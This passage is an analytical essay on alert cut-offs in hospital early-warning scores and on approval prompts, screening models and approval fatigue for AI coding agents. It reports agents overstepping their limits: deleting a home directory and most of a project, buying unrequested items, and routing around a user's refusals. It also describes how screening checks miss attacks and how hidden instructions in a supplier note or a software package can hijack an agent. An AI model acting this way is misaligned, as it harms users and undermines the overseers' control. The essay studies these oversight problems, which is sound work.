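A call at a score of 5 was five times as likely to be right in the Yale hospitals as in Birmingham, although the specificity was nearly the same (94.5% and 94.8%). The difference comes mainly from the base rate, which was 0.22% in Birmingham and works out at about 1.1% at Yale. Yale's rate was higher partly because Edelson and colleagues did not exclude patients receiving palliative care. Doctors may be able to do little for some of those patients, so the higher predictive value doesn't necessarily mean the calls were more useful.

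Staff repeat the check several times a day, so the accuracy of a single check also understates how well a score works over a whole stay. At Yale, a cut-off of 5 flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated at some point before they did so, with a median warning of 31 hours. A cut-off of 7 flagged 67%, with a median warning of 8 hours. A strict cut-off therefore often flags a patient later than a sensitive one would.

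Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 flagged 63,810 more stays at Yale and caught 2,817 more deteriorations, or about one for every 23 extra stays flagged. On these figures, the lower cut-off is worthwhile if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a needless call. If a miss is 50 times as bad, this rule would favour 5 at Yale and 7 in Birmingham. However, the comparison makes the lower cut-off at Yale look better than it is, because a flagged patient may trigger many calls during one stay.

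The trade-off can be especially steep for older people. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* reports that NEWS had a sensitivity of 72% at a positive predictive value of 5%. At a predictive value of 10%, sensitivity fell to 42%.

A more accurate score can reduce calls without missing many more emergencies. At its moderate-risk cut-off, a machine-learning score called eCART flagged 41,540 fewer hospital stays than NEWS did at a cut-off of 5, and caught 66 fewer deteriorations. Its median warning time was shorter, at 22 hours. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART, so an independent comparison would be useful. Complexity alone doesn't guarantee better results, since NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, did better than another AI score, the Epic Deterioration Index.

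### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

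The model's AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At a cut-off of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, and doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged. A number needed to evaluate that includes patients whom staff are already treating therefore overstates how useful a model is.

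In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order may come too late to help.

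Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. They set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

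| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, per stay | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases. The Michigan analysis also excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model can't give reliable warnings for such patients.

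The workload remains high, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Counting sepsis at any later point in the stay lowers the number to between 4 and 8, but an alert several days early does little to help a doctor decide whether to start antibiotics now. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

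Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the results depend on whether patients or predictions are counted. They tested the second version of the sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston.

| | Judging each stay by its highest score | Judging the scores hour by hour |
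|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The first method covers the whole stay for patients who never develop sepsis, but only the eight hours before sepsis for those who do, so it leaves out false alerts from earlier in their stays. The hourly method is closer to what a doctor experiences, although its results depend on how far ahead the researchers look.

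Both teams also considered muting the model for eight hours after each alert. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the workload. In the Boston data, muting lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, hardly better than chance, and Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts caused later useful ones to be muted. That figure may overstate the danger, because a doctor who has seen the first alert may watch the patient more closely while alerts are muted. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should still test its cut-off with muting switched on.

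### A cut-off that fits the staff available

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, set its cut-off to match the number of alerts its staff could handle. Its Advance Alert Monitor uses laboratory results and existing illnesses as well as vital signs. Pankhurst and colleagues report that the chosen cut-off produces 2.8 alerts per 100 patients per day, compared with 12.3 in Birmingham for a NEWS2 cut-off of 5 and one call per patient. Specially trained nurses review the alerts remotely before involving the ward, which spares ward staff most of the false alerts.

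Kaiser Permanente (2020) reported that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert when the system was in use, versus 20.4% in a comparison group. Some of that gap came from differences between the two groups of patients. After adjusting for them, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, found a 16% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 10 to 22%).

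This is some of the best evidence that an early-warning system with few alerts can save lives. It doesn't show that the cut-off was the reason, because Kaiser introduced the model, the remote nurses and new ways of working at the same time. The study also didn't compare the cut-off with a more sensitive one, which might have saved more patients or overwhelmed the nurses.

### Whether staff follow the rules

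A cut-off can help only if staff make the calls it requires. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites estimates that staff fail to escalate in 10 to 50% of cases. These estimates imply that staff escalate in 50 to 90% of cases, a range that includes the 74% at which the two cut-offs in the illustration do equally well. They don't show whether staff would escalate more often with a stricter cut-off. To find out, researchers would have to compare response rates at different cut-offs in similar wards.

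Staff don't always respond as prescribed, even to very high scores. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* examined responses to scores of 7 or more, for which NEWS2 prescribes continuous monitoring. Staff completed a set of vital signs within an hour for 43% of the patients who survived, compared with 72% of those who died. They also escalated care less often for the survivors.

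The patients who died tended to have higher scores to begin with, and staff probably responded more to those who looked sicker, so a link between checks and deaths doesn't show that checking on patients kills them. The same problem affects studies that link delayed escalation to more deaths. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* points out that staff may not have escalated some patients because they were already receiving all the treatment that doctors considered appropriate. Deaths among these patients would make failure to escalate look more harmful than it was.

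Interviews suggest that some staff make the calls without believing they are needed. In *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, one nurse described apologising to doctors because the chart required a call, and said, "Sometimes I dread ringing doctors even though you have to." Another followed the protocol for a patient she thought was stable, whose blood pressure was only just low enough to score. A doctor who received such calls said it "felt like a box checking exercise". A hospital that measured only whether nurses had phoned would record full compliance in these cases, without knowing how carefully the doctor then examined the patient.

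### The case for keeping cut-offs sensitive

The main argument for a sensitive cut-off is that many kinds of deterioration are easier to treat early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies that link each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. Edelson and colleagues cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. At Yale, a cut-off of 5 gave at least four hours' warning for three-quarters of the patients who deteriorated, while a cut-off of 7 gave no warning for at least a quarter of them.

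A rough calculation shows how strong this argument could be. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the study by Wong and colleagues died in hospital. If an hour's delay raises that risk by a relative 4%, to 10.4%, then treating 250 patients an hour sooner prevents one death. At 21 to 35 alerts per case, that takes about 5,000 to 9,000 alerts. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend roughly 440 to 730 hours for each life saved, which many people would consider well worth the time.

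The calculation assumes that staff act on every alert, that each true alert brings treatment forward by an hour, and that the delay itself causes the extra deaths. If staff acted on only half of the alerts, they would save half as many lives. The lost time could also harm other patients, as Pankhurst and colleagues fear.

The evidence that early-warning scores save lives is weak, although many hospitals use them. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found only low-certainty evidence that using either score reduced deaths in hospital. The apparent benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, without a control group. The randomised trial and the other studies with a comparison group showed no improvement. A real benefit may have been too small for them to detect, or staff may not have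 responded to the calls well enough to reduce deaths.

A hospital can also keep a low cut-off and use a first response that takes less staff time. Under the cost rule, a smaller C_F lowers the risk at which a call is worthwhile. If a miss is 50 times as bad as sending a doctor needlessly but 500 times as bad as having a nurse take a needless second look, the hospital should call the doctor at a risk of about 2% and the nurse at about 0.2%. Under NEWS2, which works roughly this way, a nurse assesses anyone who scores at least 1. But in Birmingham 91% of patients reached that score on an average day, so even a quick second look would add up to a lot of work.

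## AI agents: what happens to users who are asked too often

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps. An agent that asks permission before risky actions has a cut-off too, which is the level of risk at which it asks. If it asks about every step that might do harm, it will seldom do harm without warning, but almost all its questions will concern harmless steps. Its principal, the person it acts for and refers decisions to, may then start rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them.

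Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and test software on a programmer's own computer.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

The language model in a coding agent can only write text, so to change a file or run a program, it writes a request. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that one session can run to hundreds of these steps. Before any step, the harness can show the command in an approval prompt and wait for the user, who can typically allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse.

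Rules about when to ask are simplest for built-in tools that do one thing, such as editing a named file. Zhong and colleagues found these default settings in six coding agents:

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex | Goes ahead | Asks before reading, refuses to change |
| OpenCode | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
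| Cursor | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

Six agents with five different policies suggest that developers have not settled on a common cut-off.

Shell commands are harder to judge. A shell command is a line of text that can start any program on the computer, and harnesses compare it with lists of safe and dangerous patterns. But a filter that stops the usual delete command won't stop a line of Python code that deletes the same file. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet it runs whatever code the file contains. A cautious harness therefore has to ask about every command that it doesn't recognise as safe. The result, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day for each developer. (Anthropic is the AI company that makes Claude Code.)

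In a hypothetical case, an agent runs 200 commands a day, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the harness asks the user about every command, the user gets 1,000 questions in a five-day week and should refuse only one. On the Philadelphia children's ward, a larger share of alarms needed action, about one in 235.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command among an AI agent's approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

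Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a feature in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions, and this automated check blocked 89%. The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

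Using the testers as a second line of defence would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like approval fatigue. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If everyone had refused at the early rate, there would have been roughly 179 refusals instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals.

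Fatigue could explain more if it includes habits formed before the test. People who have clicked through thousands of prompts at work may bring the habit with them, as a nurse may after ten years of alarms on a ward. Or the testers may not have recognised the command as dangerous. They also had little reason to care, since they were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

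The comparison between early and late prompts may also reflect factors other than the number of prompts. People who reach 50 prompts may be those who click fastest or whose task has gone badly, and anyone may be tired by the end of a session for reasons unrelated to the prompts. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late.

Anthropic published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack that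 hides instructions in material the agent reads.

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action refused these seven 59.6% of the time.

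The prompts in Yan's experiment were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The number of prompts is probably not the whole explanation, because another group answered only ten, which a model had selected, and refused slightly less of the overreach (53.9%). However, even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

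### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, and suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Neither figure alone is strong evidence of reflexive clicking, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. The 3% that users refuse might include every dangerous command or none.

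Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic's explanation is that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because a plan arrives when the user is thinking about the task and is written in ordinary language.

But a plan also contains more to object to than a single command. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection to a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject plans about 13 times as often as single commands without paying more attention to each step. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is dangerous.

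Even if this less flattering explanation is right, plan review has an advantage, because the user reads one plan instead of being interrupted 16 times. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, not the commands it will later run. In the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 cases and went beyond the task in 50. A plan might have revealed some of these, but it would hardly have helped in the 27 cases where the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent, for example, tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell uses the same symbol for it.

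Reviewing larger requests, such as sets of code changes, can become routine too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and their average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of code written by people declined over the same months in the same projects.

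Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That inference is weak because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Even in the later reviews, reviewers approved less than two-fifths of the time.

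### What programmers say they do

For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, some of which allowed several answers:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
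| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check more carefully when a request would change or delete files or give the agent wider powers | 76.6% |

The interviews suggest several reasons for careless approval. One person stopped caring because the requests were always similar, and also said there were too many to go through. Another often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". One person who reads every request called it exhausting.

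Most respondents said they paid more attention when the risk was higher, much as the Philadelphia nurses seem to have done. But the nurses' behavior could be checked on video, whereas this survey relies on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than reported. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a planted command of the kind that people say they check.

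Many users avoid permission prompts by changing the settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to watching for trouble. The Decoder reports, citing an earlier Anthropic study, that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that this share rises with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Switching prompts off therefore doesn't always mean giving up supervision, but a user who interrupts only after seeing a file disappear can't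 prevent the deletion.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known harm. They labelled the causes of each report, sometimes more than one, with the help of an AI agent and reviewed its work by hand.

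Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not give the user enough information to judge the command. For example, the prompt might show a routine command to build a program, with no sign that the build would read the user's secret keys.

In most of these 105 cases no prompt appeared, whereas approval fatigue is usually described as seeing a warning and clicking past it. Zhong and colleagues think users switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. That is probably true of many users, but some may just want to leave the agent working while they do something else. It is similarly unclear why hospital staff had turned off the alarms in the Joint Commission's data.

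Restrictive settings can also backfire by leading users to turn them off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Like the Joint Commission's database, this collection contains only reports of harm, so it can't show how much switching prompts off increases the risk. User review was also the least common of the three groups of causes. Faults in the harness contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168.

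### A simulation in which more questions reduce safety

The calculation with two early-warning cut-offs showed that a stricter cut-off can help more patients if frequent calls make staff respond less. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied similar reasoning to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Software scores each action for risk, sends those above a cut-off to a simulated human reviewer, and lets the rest go ahead.

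The simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. The table shows the results for reviewers who begin to tire at different points:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions referred at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
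|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety is highest when the software refers some actions to a reviewer, but not all. If it refers too few, it allows dangerous actions itself, and if it refers too many, the reviewer tires and approves them.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. A reviewer whose accuracy stayed constant would catch more dangerous actions with every additional referral, with no peak below 100%. Even when fresh, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, which is lower than the simulated reviewer's reliability when completely exhausted. Fewer prompts would help people like them much less than prompts they could understand.

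### How prompts differ from alarms

An alarm signals that something may already be happening to a patient, but the nurse can finish another task first. An approval prompt appears before the agent acts, and the agent stops until the user answers. Ignoring a prompt is therefore safe, but the work doesn't get done.

Fatigue looks different in users who approve an AI agent's actions than in nurses who respond to alarms. The easy response to an unwanted alarm is to do nothing, so a tired nurse responds late or not at all. A tired user responds quickly, because the easy response to a prompt is to approve it, and the harm comes from what they approve. Hospital researchers look for slow responses, but a company trying to detect approval fatigue would have to look for fast ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether review times fall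 while approval rates stay the same.

False alarms make a monitor seem less reliable, but each harmless question makes an agent seem more reliable, because everything it has proposed has turned out well. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they supervise an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. That is a reasonable use of experience, but it leaves users least attentive just before a rare mistake.

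A prompt gives more information than the text messages that the Philadelphia nurses received. But in checking a prompt, programmers are closer to the nurse in another room than to air traffic controllers, who can check an alert at a glance. Programmers can read the command, but they would usually have to open and study the script it runs to know what it does.

Unlike a bedside monitor, which gives the same alarm whether the nurse is alert or exhausted, agents can also learn from users' answers, because developers train language models partly on people's reactions to their output. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success, training will produce more of the same, and the next user will have even less to examine. This can happen without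 any developer intending it, because the training rewards approval when the real aim is correct action.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for this loop but don't show that training has made any agent's requests harder to scrutinise. They support the argument with research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them. A simpler version of the loop needs no new training, because some permission systems use past approvals to predict future ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference, in which case these systems would base future approvals on careless ones.

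One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued the work in another way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to find another way, but a person who refuses one command may have meant to rule out the whole idea.

### Screening by a second model

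Auto mode, the check in Anthropic's experiment, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without asking. A second model screens other actions, such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

A quick yes-or-no filter screens each action first and tends to block doubtful ones. A slower stage then rechecks whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent had gone further than the user authorised.

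| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A clinical cut-off involves the same trade-off. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one in 92 of the quick filter's blocks would be correct, compared with about one in six for the two stages together. But the two stages together miss more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and Anthropic has since changed the check.

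When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The remaining prompts should therefore come from sessions where something unusual is happening, and more of them should deserve a refusal. Users may still approve them. In Yan's experiment, the screening model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them.

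Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but a model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

### Prompts that state consequences

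A prompt can also give the user more help in deciding whether to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful user might approve.

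The researchers designed a prompt that shows the user's original instruction and what the action would do, given the earlier steps. In this example, it would show that the attachment contains data from the individual invoices. They tested it on 80 volunteers in four groups of 20. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
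|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The instruction and the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Users who were given more information clearly made fewer unsafe approvals. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence is better than showing the full log. The adjusted difference favored stating the consequence by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

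The detailed prompt worked better than the short one but took twice as long to answer. At 100 prompts a day, users would spend about 55 minutes on decisions instead of 27, which would give them another reason to switch prompts off. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation is the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and their experiment could not test it. Detailed prompts therefore seem best suited to agents that rarely ask.

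### Saving questions for what cannot be undone

A wrongly edited file is a much more serious problem if the user can't restore it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

Zhong and colleagues go further and try to make most actions reversible. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them at the end. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. The user must still approve access to sensitive files such as secret keys, because reading them can't be undone.

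In 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. However, this works only if the user reads the final review carefully, and users may be as tempted to skim a long list of changes as a series of prompts. The system also can't recall an email or restore a database on another company's server.

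Another way to ask less is to let users set rules in advance. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so users still had to make most decisions later. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked less overreach overall than people who were asked to approve every action.

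The reason for this result is unclear. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no wanted ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so preferring to decide later was understandable.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among an agent's requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and giving reviewers a break or other work if they miss one. Planted errors would raise the share of requests that deserve a refusal, which in laboratory experiments makes people respond more. But employers could use the results to rate their staff, and reviewers would spend time on problems that aren't real.

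### Who decides when the agent doesn't ask

Most ways of making an agent ask less often rely more on the judgement of the agent or the model that screens its actions. This is a serious objection to asking less, because often only the user can answer the skipped questions. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had failed to stop, and found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. If asked, the user could immediately say whether they meant that.

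A single screening model also makes the same mistake for everyone who uses it, and an attacker can look for such mistakes in advance. Willison describes a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running its tests, using a program that steals data. He doubts any version of auto mode could catch this, and would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

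Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the prompts were achieving. Anthropic calls its check a large improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that both groups are large, although some of the 47.7% who say they read carefully may overestimate how much they notice.

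Developers' published guidance increasingly treats excessive questions as a safety problem in themselves. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding agent Cursor, say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, and they describe autonomy as a dial instead of a switch. Anthropic's guidance is more specific about where the line should be. By default, auto mode should block actions that:

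- destroy data or send it outside the organisation
- weaken security, for example by disabling logs
- rely on code, passwords or services that the user never approved
- bypass review or affect other people's work.

The check treats anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, it does not count "Can we fix this?" as permission to fix it. Because these rules depend on an action's consequences and on what the user has said, they suit the problem better than a list of forbidden commands but are harder to apply consistently.

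Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. Someone who rarely sees a prompt may have more attention to give to such a change, but may also be out of practice, which is Mitchell and colleagues' main worry about people who supervise increasingly capable agents. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's tested which effect is stronger, since both lasted a single session.
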